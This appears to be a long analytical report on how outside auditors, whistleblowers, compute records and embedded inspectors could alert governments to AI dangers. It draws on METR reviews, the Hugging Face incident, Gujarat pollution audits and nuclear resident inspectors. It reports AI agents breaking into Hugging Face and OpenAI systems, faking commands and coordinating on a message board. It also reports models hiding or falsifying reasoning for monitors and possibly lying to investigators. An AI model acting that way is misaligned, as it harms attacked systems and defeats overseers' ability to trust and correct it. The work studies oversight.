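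*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, sets out METR's opinion of this argument. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, including material that Anthropic removed from the public version, but they based the review on that document alone and call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

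METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims are, but only until it improves or its developer replaces it with a better one. The review came out three months after the date it describes, which is a long time for a conclusion that depends on models staying weak.

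Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reviewer can believe this and still think the risk was low. But an official who wanted to know whether there was an emergency would have learned mostly that METR doubted there was one, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's evidence.

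The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a description of how a monitor fails is useful to anyone trying to get past it. But people who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to know it. METR corrected that impression in one sentence without revealing the examples. An auditor can do this whenever it is free to say whether the withheld evidence is better or worse than the public evidence.

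In an earlier risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### More access and more redaction

The October review was the last under the old terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the arrangement raised questions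 about independence and transparency.

The first results appeared on 5 November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models can do most of the work of improving models, their abilities could grow faster than anyone outside the company expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement that an official would want to hear in July.

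METR could not publish much of the reasoning behind its wider findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the missing evidence mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

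| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board | Redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms | Limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some figures |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Redact anything or veto the whole review | Nothing |
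| Research acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic showed METR far more evidence for the November assessment than for the October review, but METR could publish a smaller share of what had persuaded it. This may be hard to avoid, because the best evidence of how fast a company is progressing is also what its competitors most want. The public then has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR was not entirely sure of it, reporting that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

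People disagree about how far to rely on METR. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

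METR's published criticisms count against the idea that these ties have made it lenient. It found that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and it called another inadequate five days after Anthropic announced the wider access. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access in a way that a bank can't end its supervisor's.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of its board, can also request an external review of the Risk Report, but had not done so as of August.

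### OpenAI chooses the questions

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, was published on 26 August. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for the report OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked commands or outputs, all apparently small tests.

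OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover and agreed on seven questions with them. METR gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July but says nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, so in practice the investigation covered one week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

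The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them. None was about what any employee knew. The official dates included the security alert of 27 June, which led staff to the message board two weeks before the break-in, but the scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated, its safeguards, and its planned repairs. The agents' message boards in May and their attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July fell outside the dates.

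So the investigators explained the agents' behaviour thoroughly but could not examine OpenAI's. The company's behaviour matters more for judging whether a developer can be trusted to notice an emergency, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

In a financial audit, professional standards determine what the auditor must examine. If a client withholds important records, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. METR had no such standards to invoke, but it had secured the right to describe its scope, so readers can see what is missing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In August they could not run the model responsible for most of the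 attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. The origins of the behaviour in training were also out of scope.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned for two days on its premises but allowed six. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's keyword searches. When the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first, and the investigators substantially revised their report. If the visit had ended as planned, METR would have had a much poorer account of the attack and might not have known how poor it was.

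The investigators couldn't read so many long transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. They caught the model making mistakes, and they say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Its need to be invited back put it under more serious pressure. To its credit, METR admits that its staff were aware a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This conflict of interest would exist even without any payment.

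Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find something it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had overlooked. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. METR had not found the incident or asked about it, but staff came across it because they were preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

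### The White House Accord

Until the autumn, outside review depended on each company's goodwill. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Amazon, whose report had led to the June ban, did not sign. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

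The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
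| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still have met the deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that missed the deadline would face no penalty. The companies also had only four weeks to find an auditor, which favours auditors they already know.

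The controls do address the right problem. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and an auditor who checked the controls properly would examine the part of OpenAI that METR could not.

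But each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. (METR's policy on payment may rule it out for this role.) None of the dated commitments requires the auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government. The only body explicitly assigned to review compliance is a committee of the company's own board. Independent directors can be strict, but they owe their duties to the company, and an alarming finding could cost its shareholders a lot of money.

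### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board, and each factory used to pick and pay its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to try another system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

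The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 factories in their sample under the new system for two years. At these factories, they assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements as back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old arrangement, but engineers took measurements there too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

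Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful where the factory wasn't paying them. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

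These figures show how little an official could learn from a clean audit under the old system. Suppose auditors never accused an innocent factory. Out of 100 factories, 59 were over the limit and auditors reported 7 of them, so the other 52 were among the 93 that passed. The chance that a factory with a clean report was breaking the limit was therefore

52 / 93 = 56 percent

An official who had never opened the report would have put the chance at 59 percent. If the new system cut those 52 false passes by 80 percent, to about 10, about 51 reports would be clean and the chance would fall to about 20 percent, which would make the audits worth reading.

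### What carries over to AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire auditors. The accord could have included this levy, which six of the richest technology companies in the world could easily afford.

However, it would not remove the pressure that METR described. METR did not depend on OpenAI for money, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and read the transcripts. Gujarat's factories could not refuse an audit, and who pays an AI auditor will not matter much until the auditor has the same legal right of access.

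Random assignment is harder to copy because few organisations can audit a frontier developer. With six companies and a handful of auditors, the same people will keep working together even if auditors are assigned at random. An auditor also needs months to learn a developer's systems, and reassigning it every year would waste that knowledge. A public body could still choose the auditor, which would at least stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

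Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because each auditor took many readings. If engineers repeat a fifth of them, an auditor who falsifies *k* readings has a 0.8^*k* chance of going undetected, or about 11 percent for ten false readings. A developer's auditor may produce only one long report a year, so somebody would have to check every report.

Checkers would also need something better than random samples. A check on any ordinary day will usually catch a factory that breaks the limit, but the worst events inside an AI company are extremely rare. Anthropic found four break-ins among roughly 481 million transcripts. If each one occupied a single transcript, a checker who read a million at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding any of them. A more useful test would be to plant realistic but harmless incidents in the records and see whether the auditor found them.

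The largest difference is that Gujarat had a limit to measure against. Engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but honest teams could disagree about whether a model is misaligned even after reading the same logs. Back-checks would better suit simpler questions, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day or whether staff stopped a test after an alert. The events at OpenAI over the summer showed that those questions are worth asking.

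### Where the findings go

In Gujarat the audits went to the pollution control board, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity. The factories probably cleaned up because the board would now learn the truth and could act on it. METR's findings go to the company first, and the public gets an edited version. Officials can read that version too, but METR's published terms don't give them the evidence that Anthropic removed.

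At present, an audit gives most of the knowledge to another private body. The public gets the auditor's verdict and sometimes a hint about what is missing. This is still useful, because officials who read in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked had a reason to ask more questions. But the state gets no independent source of evidence. Audits under the accord may reveal even less, because METR insists on publishing, while an auditor hired under the accord has no stated duty to do so.

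A law could change this by requiring auditors to send their full findings to a body such as CAISI when they send them to the company, and to report urgent dangers within a day or two. Anthropic redacted evidence because the evidence could help competitors, which is a much weaker reason to withhold it from officials bound to secrecy. Without such a law, an auditor that found records of another Hugging Face breach next January could take them to the company that hired it, and the company would decide whom to tell.

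## Employees' warnings and other ways round the company

An auditor usually reports first to the company that gave it access, but an employee can go straight to an official or a journalist. In an Axios story of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The story relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew of the internal debates.

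By their account, the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

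OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied what the staff had said.

### What an official could do with the story

An official who read the story would not learn which models the sources meant, how many tests had gone wrong or what had happened in them. "Difficult to control" might mean that a model had attacked another company's servers, or that it kept editing files it had been told to leave alone. Nobody can question an unnamed source, and the most frightened employees are probably the most likely to call a reporter.

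The employees who have given warnings have seen the models, and some have spoken under their own names. A researcher called Marks resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

Suppose officials put the chance of an emergency at 2 percent, and such a story is three times as likely to appear if there is an emergency as if there isn't. After reading it, they should put the chance at about 6 percent. That is still below the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example, so they should not act.

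California's SB 53 requires developers to report some kinds of deception by their models, so the state's Office of Emergency Services could have checked its files on the afternoon of 24 November to see whether either company had filed such a report. If neither had, the state could have put a specific question to both companies.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Four months earlier, on 28 July, staff had published a warning, "Pacing the Frontier", which most of them signed by name. It argues that AI companies may soon automate their own research and that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

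akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list made that day, counts 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. By the next afternoon there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports.

The letter had support from AI companies. OpenAI endorsed it, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic's chief executive signed it, that it does not ask for a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Officials therefore learned little from the letter that the companies had not already told them, and it warned of a possible future danger, not a present one. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their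 names, even though at least one chief executive had signed. People who are that cautious about expressing an opinion their company approves of will be much more cautious about disclosing a fact without its approval.

Officials who took such warnings seriously had few ideas about what to do with them. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws wrote their own open letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They asked the developers themselves to work together on slowing down.

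### What California protects

An employee with evidence, such as a log or a failed test, has some legal protection in California. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, if the employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

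Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for warnings, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the warnings with officers and directors every quarter. This could have helped OpenAI in June, when several groups of staff had each seen part of what its agents were doing, but only if one of them had thought it serious enough to report.

The protection has large gaps. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether this means a small safety team or most of the company. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the Act, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. That danger must also be catastrophic as the Act defines it, whereas existing New York law protects employees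 who warn of serious harm to one person.

Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but late amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state can impose a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

The Act does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent. Staff who spoke to Mills therefore chose the route with the least protection, although a newspaper story at least makes the company reply. An employee who takes the same worry to the attorney general is better protected, but LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

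### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate sent it to a committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

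The bill would cover far more people and dangers than SB 53. It would protect contractors and former staff, let them report to any member of Congress, and require only a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffer retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

However, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, not reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want this wording removed because an employer could call almost any response appropriate. In November, for example, OpenAI could have cited its new safety requirements, and Anthropic could have cited its delayed training.

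The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. METR's evaluators read some of the most sensitive records at Anthropic and OpenAI, but METR takes no payment from OpenAI. This keeps its staff independent, though it probably also means the bill would not protect them against OpenAI.

### Contracts, shares and clearances

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would only make such contracts unenforceable, which is weaker because employees may not know that a frightening clause is void. Sayidali and colleagues cite the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, on this point. They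 propose copying a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that lets the commission fine a company merely for imposing such an agreement. One case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty.

Lost shares are harder to compensate for. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year out of work would come to about $557,000, roughly equal to a year's full pay. But the engineer could still lose unvested shares from earlier grants, which may be worth several times their annual salary.

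At a private company, staff also depend on the employer for chances to sell. That hold has presumably weakened at Anthropic, which has since listed its shares. But a listed company's staff can watch the price fall on the day of a warning, along with their colleagues' savings. (For employees on work visas there is a worse threat, since losing the job can mean having to leave the country.)

Security clearances may soon restrict employees' warnings too, because the NSA wants AI staff who do sensitive cryptography work to hold them. A person who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison, and the federal bill would not protect them because it covers only "lawful" acts. The government can also revoke a clearance, which can end the person's job, and a 1988 Supreme Court decision made the reasons very hard to challenge. Clearances would keep information from the public and foreign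 governments more than from the US government, because cleared staff could talk to the NSA more freely than they can now, though that would be little help to an employee whose complaint was about the NSA.

### Records of computing use

A state could also try to learn of a dangerous model without help from anyone inside the company. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and when a developer rents them, their owner has billing records. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a draft of SB 53 dated 2 September 2025 would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The official summary of the 5 September version no longer lists this duty.

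These records could give officials early warning more reliably than any other route round the company. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a customer who rents 100,000 chips can carry out 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, in about 29 days. An official who received weekly figures would know before training finished that somebody might be training a frontier model.

But the official could not tell from the computing bills what the model could do. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to break into computers, so its bills would have looked like those for a model that was better at ordinary programming. The same monthly usage could come from a hundred small experiments or from answering many customers. Developers can also make a finished model more dangerous with comparatively little computing by training it further or giving it better tools.

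The cloud provider is not always independent of the AI developer. Google trains its models on its own machines, so it holds the provider's records as well as the developer's. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which both compete with it.

### Spies, public models and a state model

Intelligence agencies could in principle obtain anything, including test results and the model's weights. With the weights, government testers could run the model themselves with its safeguards off. More often an agency would intercept a conversation in which an engineer sounds worried, which is about as much as Mills had. Nobody can say how late such news would arrive, because that depends on luck and access.

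Spying is also least available to the United States, which has the most frontier developers. American law restricts spying on Americans, so the NSA can look for secrets far more freely in a Chinese laboratory than in one in San Francisco. A country such as Spain could spy on an American developer, but it would be spying on an ally, and it could hardly raise the alarm about anything it found without revealing how it knew.

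Studying released models is legal and cheap, and it produces good evidence because officials can repeat any test, but outsiders have to wait for the release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got its first Anthropic model of that class on 9 June, 15 weeks later. Even then, the model had safeguards that outsiders could not switch off. Testers have full control of an open-weight model, but the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months, and nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

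Some AI models are never released. Anthropic's staff heavily used a model identified as "Model 2" in the company's Risk Report for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A government could instead train its own frontier model. It would own the logs and could test the model at any stage, and its staff would learn to interpret other developers' evidence. It might also find some dangers independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with encryption. A training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and 500 engineers would add about $280 million a year at Anthropic's median pay. The United States could afford this, but most countries could not.

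A state laboratory that trailed the companies by six months would find most dangers six months late. Its model would also be trained differently, so even if it behaved well, officials could not conclude that OpenAI's did. And the state would become another developer, with an unsafe model to contain and its own reasons to keep quiet about it.

### Enough for an inquiry, or for an emergency measure

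An inquiry costs far less than an emergency measure, so much weaker evidence can justify it. In the earlier case, emergency measures cost a tenth as much as the disaster. If an inquiry costs a thousandth as much as the disaster and finds a real danger one time in ten, it is worth holding whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1.1 percent. Officials who put the chance at 2 percent before any warning should therefore already be making inquiries. Their main obstacles are not knowing where to look and lacking the power to demand an answer, and a warning can remove at least the first.

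An emergency measure needs evidence that somebody other than the source can check:

| What officials have | Enough for an inquiry? | Enough for an emergency measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed staff quoted in the press | Yes | No |
| An employee with logs or test results | Yes | Yes, if testers can confirm them |
| Records of a large training run | Yes, if nobody has declared the run | No |
| An intercepted conversation | Yes | Rarely |
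| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes, after testing |
| A released model | Yes | Yes, after testing |
| A danger found in the state's own model | Yes | Only if other developers' models share it |

If an American company keeps a model internal, the US government's best hope of learning about a danger without relying on the company is an employee who has documents. An employee who hands them over takes a large legal risk, because they may be trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, and training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

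## Nuclear resident inspectors as a model for inspectors inside AI companies

An employee who takes a company's documents to the government runs a large legal risk, but a government inspector stationed there could read them as part of the job. American nuclear power plants have had such inspectors since the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, calls them resident inspectors, and some proposals for AI companies are modelled on them.

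### How resident inspection works

NRC inspectors used to visit plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for and evaluating inspections, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative office. NRC staff acknowledged in a 1970s paper that this approach placed "considerable confidence in records", because inspectors had few chances to watch the work themselves.

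In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor began a two-year trial in which two inspectors each covered two sites from a base nearby. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned the first 20 resident inspectors in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident slowed the programme at first because the NRC sent staff to deal with it. Forty inspectors were on site that September, nine short of the goal, but the NRC planned to have 157 at 86 sites a year later. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

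In December 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can bring them safety concerns.

Federal regulations require a plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The company must also provide an office, and it may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Plants pay for inspections through fees, but the money goes to the government, and the NRC chooses the inspectors.

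Keeping inspectors objective has been a main concern since the programme began, according to a paper from the NRC (1997). Inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. They must disclose any existing relationship with its employees, and the agency discourages them from going to social events with plant staff, though such events are probably hard to avoid in a small town with one large employer.

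A resident inspector alone can't shut down a reactor, but the NRC can order an immediate shutdown. It did so in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after hearing that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Managers who know the NRC can do this have a good reason to answer an inspector's questions.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when acid was corroding the lid, or head, of its reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through a cracked tube in the lid, and the acid slowly dissolved the surrounding steel. When workers repairing the tube found the damage in March 2002, the hole was about six inches deep. Only a stainless-steel liner less than half an inch thick held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the liner had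 burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

An NRC task force, the agency's inspector general and the GAO each investigated. They found that the inspectors had seen several signs of the leak. Workers normally changed the filters in the plant's radiation monitors about once a month, but by late 2001 the filters were clogging so often that they had to be changed every day or two. Boric acid also kept coating the air coolers. The inspector general found that an internal plant report from April 2000, with a photograph of rust-red deposits running down the vessel head, had been available to the NRC's inspectors at the time.

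According to the GAO's 2004 report, the inspectors didn't know that these signs could mean serious damage, so they did not fully pass them on to colleagues who might have recognised the problem. Many in the industry believed boric acid would dry into a fairly harmless powder on a hot vessel head, although the NRC had warned plants about acid corrosion in 1988. The agency also rated the company a good performer throughout, which gave nobody a reason to inspect it more closely.

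The plant's written limits didn't help much either. Its licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and measured leakage stayed well below that. The licence allowed no leakage through the vessel itself, but nobody had established that the water came from there.

Headquarters had a separate chance to act in 2001. After inspections found dangerous cracks at another plant, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check their vessel heads by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money, and that it had come to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected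 this criticism. In 2006, FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections of the head, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC was therefore in much the same position as OpenAI in early July 2026. Both had evidence of a danger, but nobody with the power to act had understood it. Having inspectors on site gave the state the evidence but not the expertise to interpret it.

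### Proposals for AI companies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating the information to senior officials, and responding. At Davis-Besse, detection partly worked and escalation failed. To address both steps, the paper proposes that the government place auditors, modelled on resident inspectors, inside companies whose models matter for national security. The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend staff meetings and interview employees about safety. Officials would also interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, because researchers are often the first to notice what a model can do.

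The warnings would go to a new emergency office with experts in AI and national security. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, prepare response plans and alert the president and national security advisers. An office like this might have recognised what the clogged filters at Davis-Besse meant. Wasil and colleagues also want regular drills, because a plan may fail the first time anyone tries it.

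In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council that would be faster to set up. Government officials and technical leaders from AI companies would meet every week to examine incidents and near misses, then send their assessment to one White House official with authority to order more government testing. Easterly thinks this would need no new law or agency. The council would help officials combine weak signals, but the companies would still decide which of their own signals to share.

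In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier developer would have to give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Companies would also assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

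These evaluators could work outside government. Amodei wants companies to share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If companies shared it only with evaluators, an evaluator might know of a danger that no official had heard about. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would partly close this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An evaluator who suspected a danger on the first day of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until three days after the assessment ended to report it.

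Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models in training, follow deployment decisions and talk to employees. It also says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

| | Wasil and colleagues' plan | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's current arrangement |
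|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Security-relevant information | Risk controls, with an assessment as each new model's training begins | Models as they take shape |
| Internal deployment | Security-relevant information | Risk controls, with an assessment for each new model | The decisions behind it |
| Test logs | Security-relevant information | Roughly what employees can see | Roughly what the company's own risk team can see |
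| Staff | Meetings and regular interviews | Roughly the contact an employee has | Direct conversations |
| Who employs the inspectors | The government | Independent organisations or regulators | METR and Accenture |

The access in the last two columns is close to what the law guarantees an NRC inspector, but the arrangements differ in who sends the inspectors and who can remove them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

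### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because companies care intensely about the rules for their industry and most voters hardly notice them. A large company may even welcome costly rules if they hurt its smaller rivals more.

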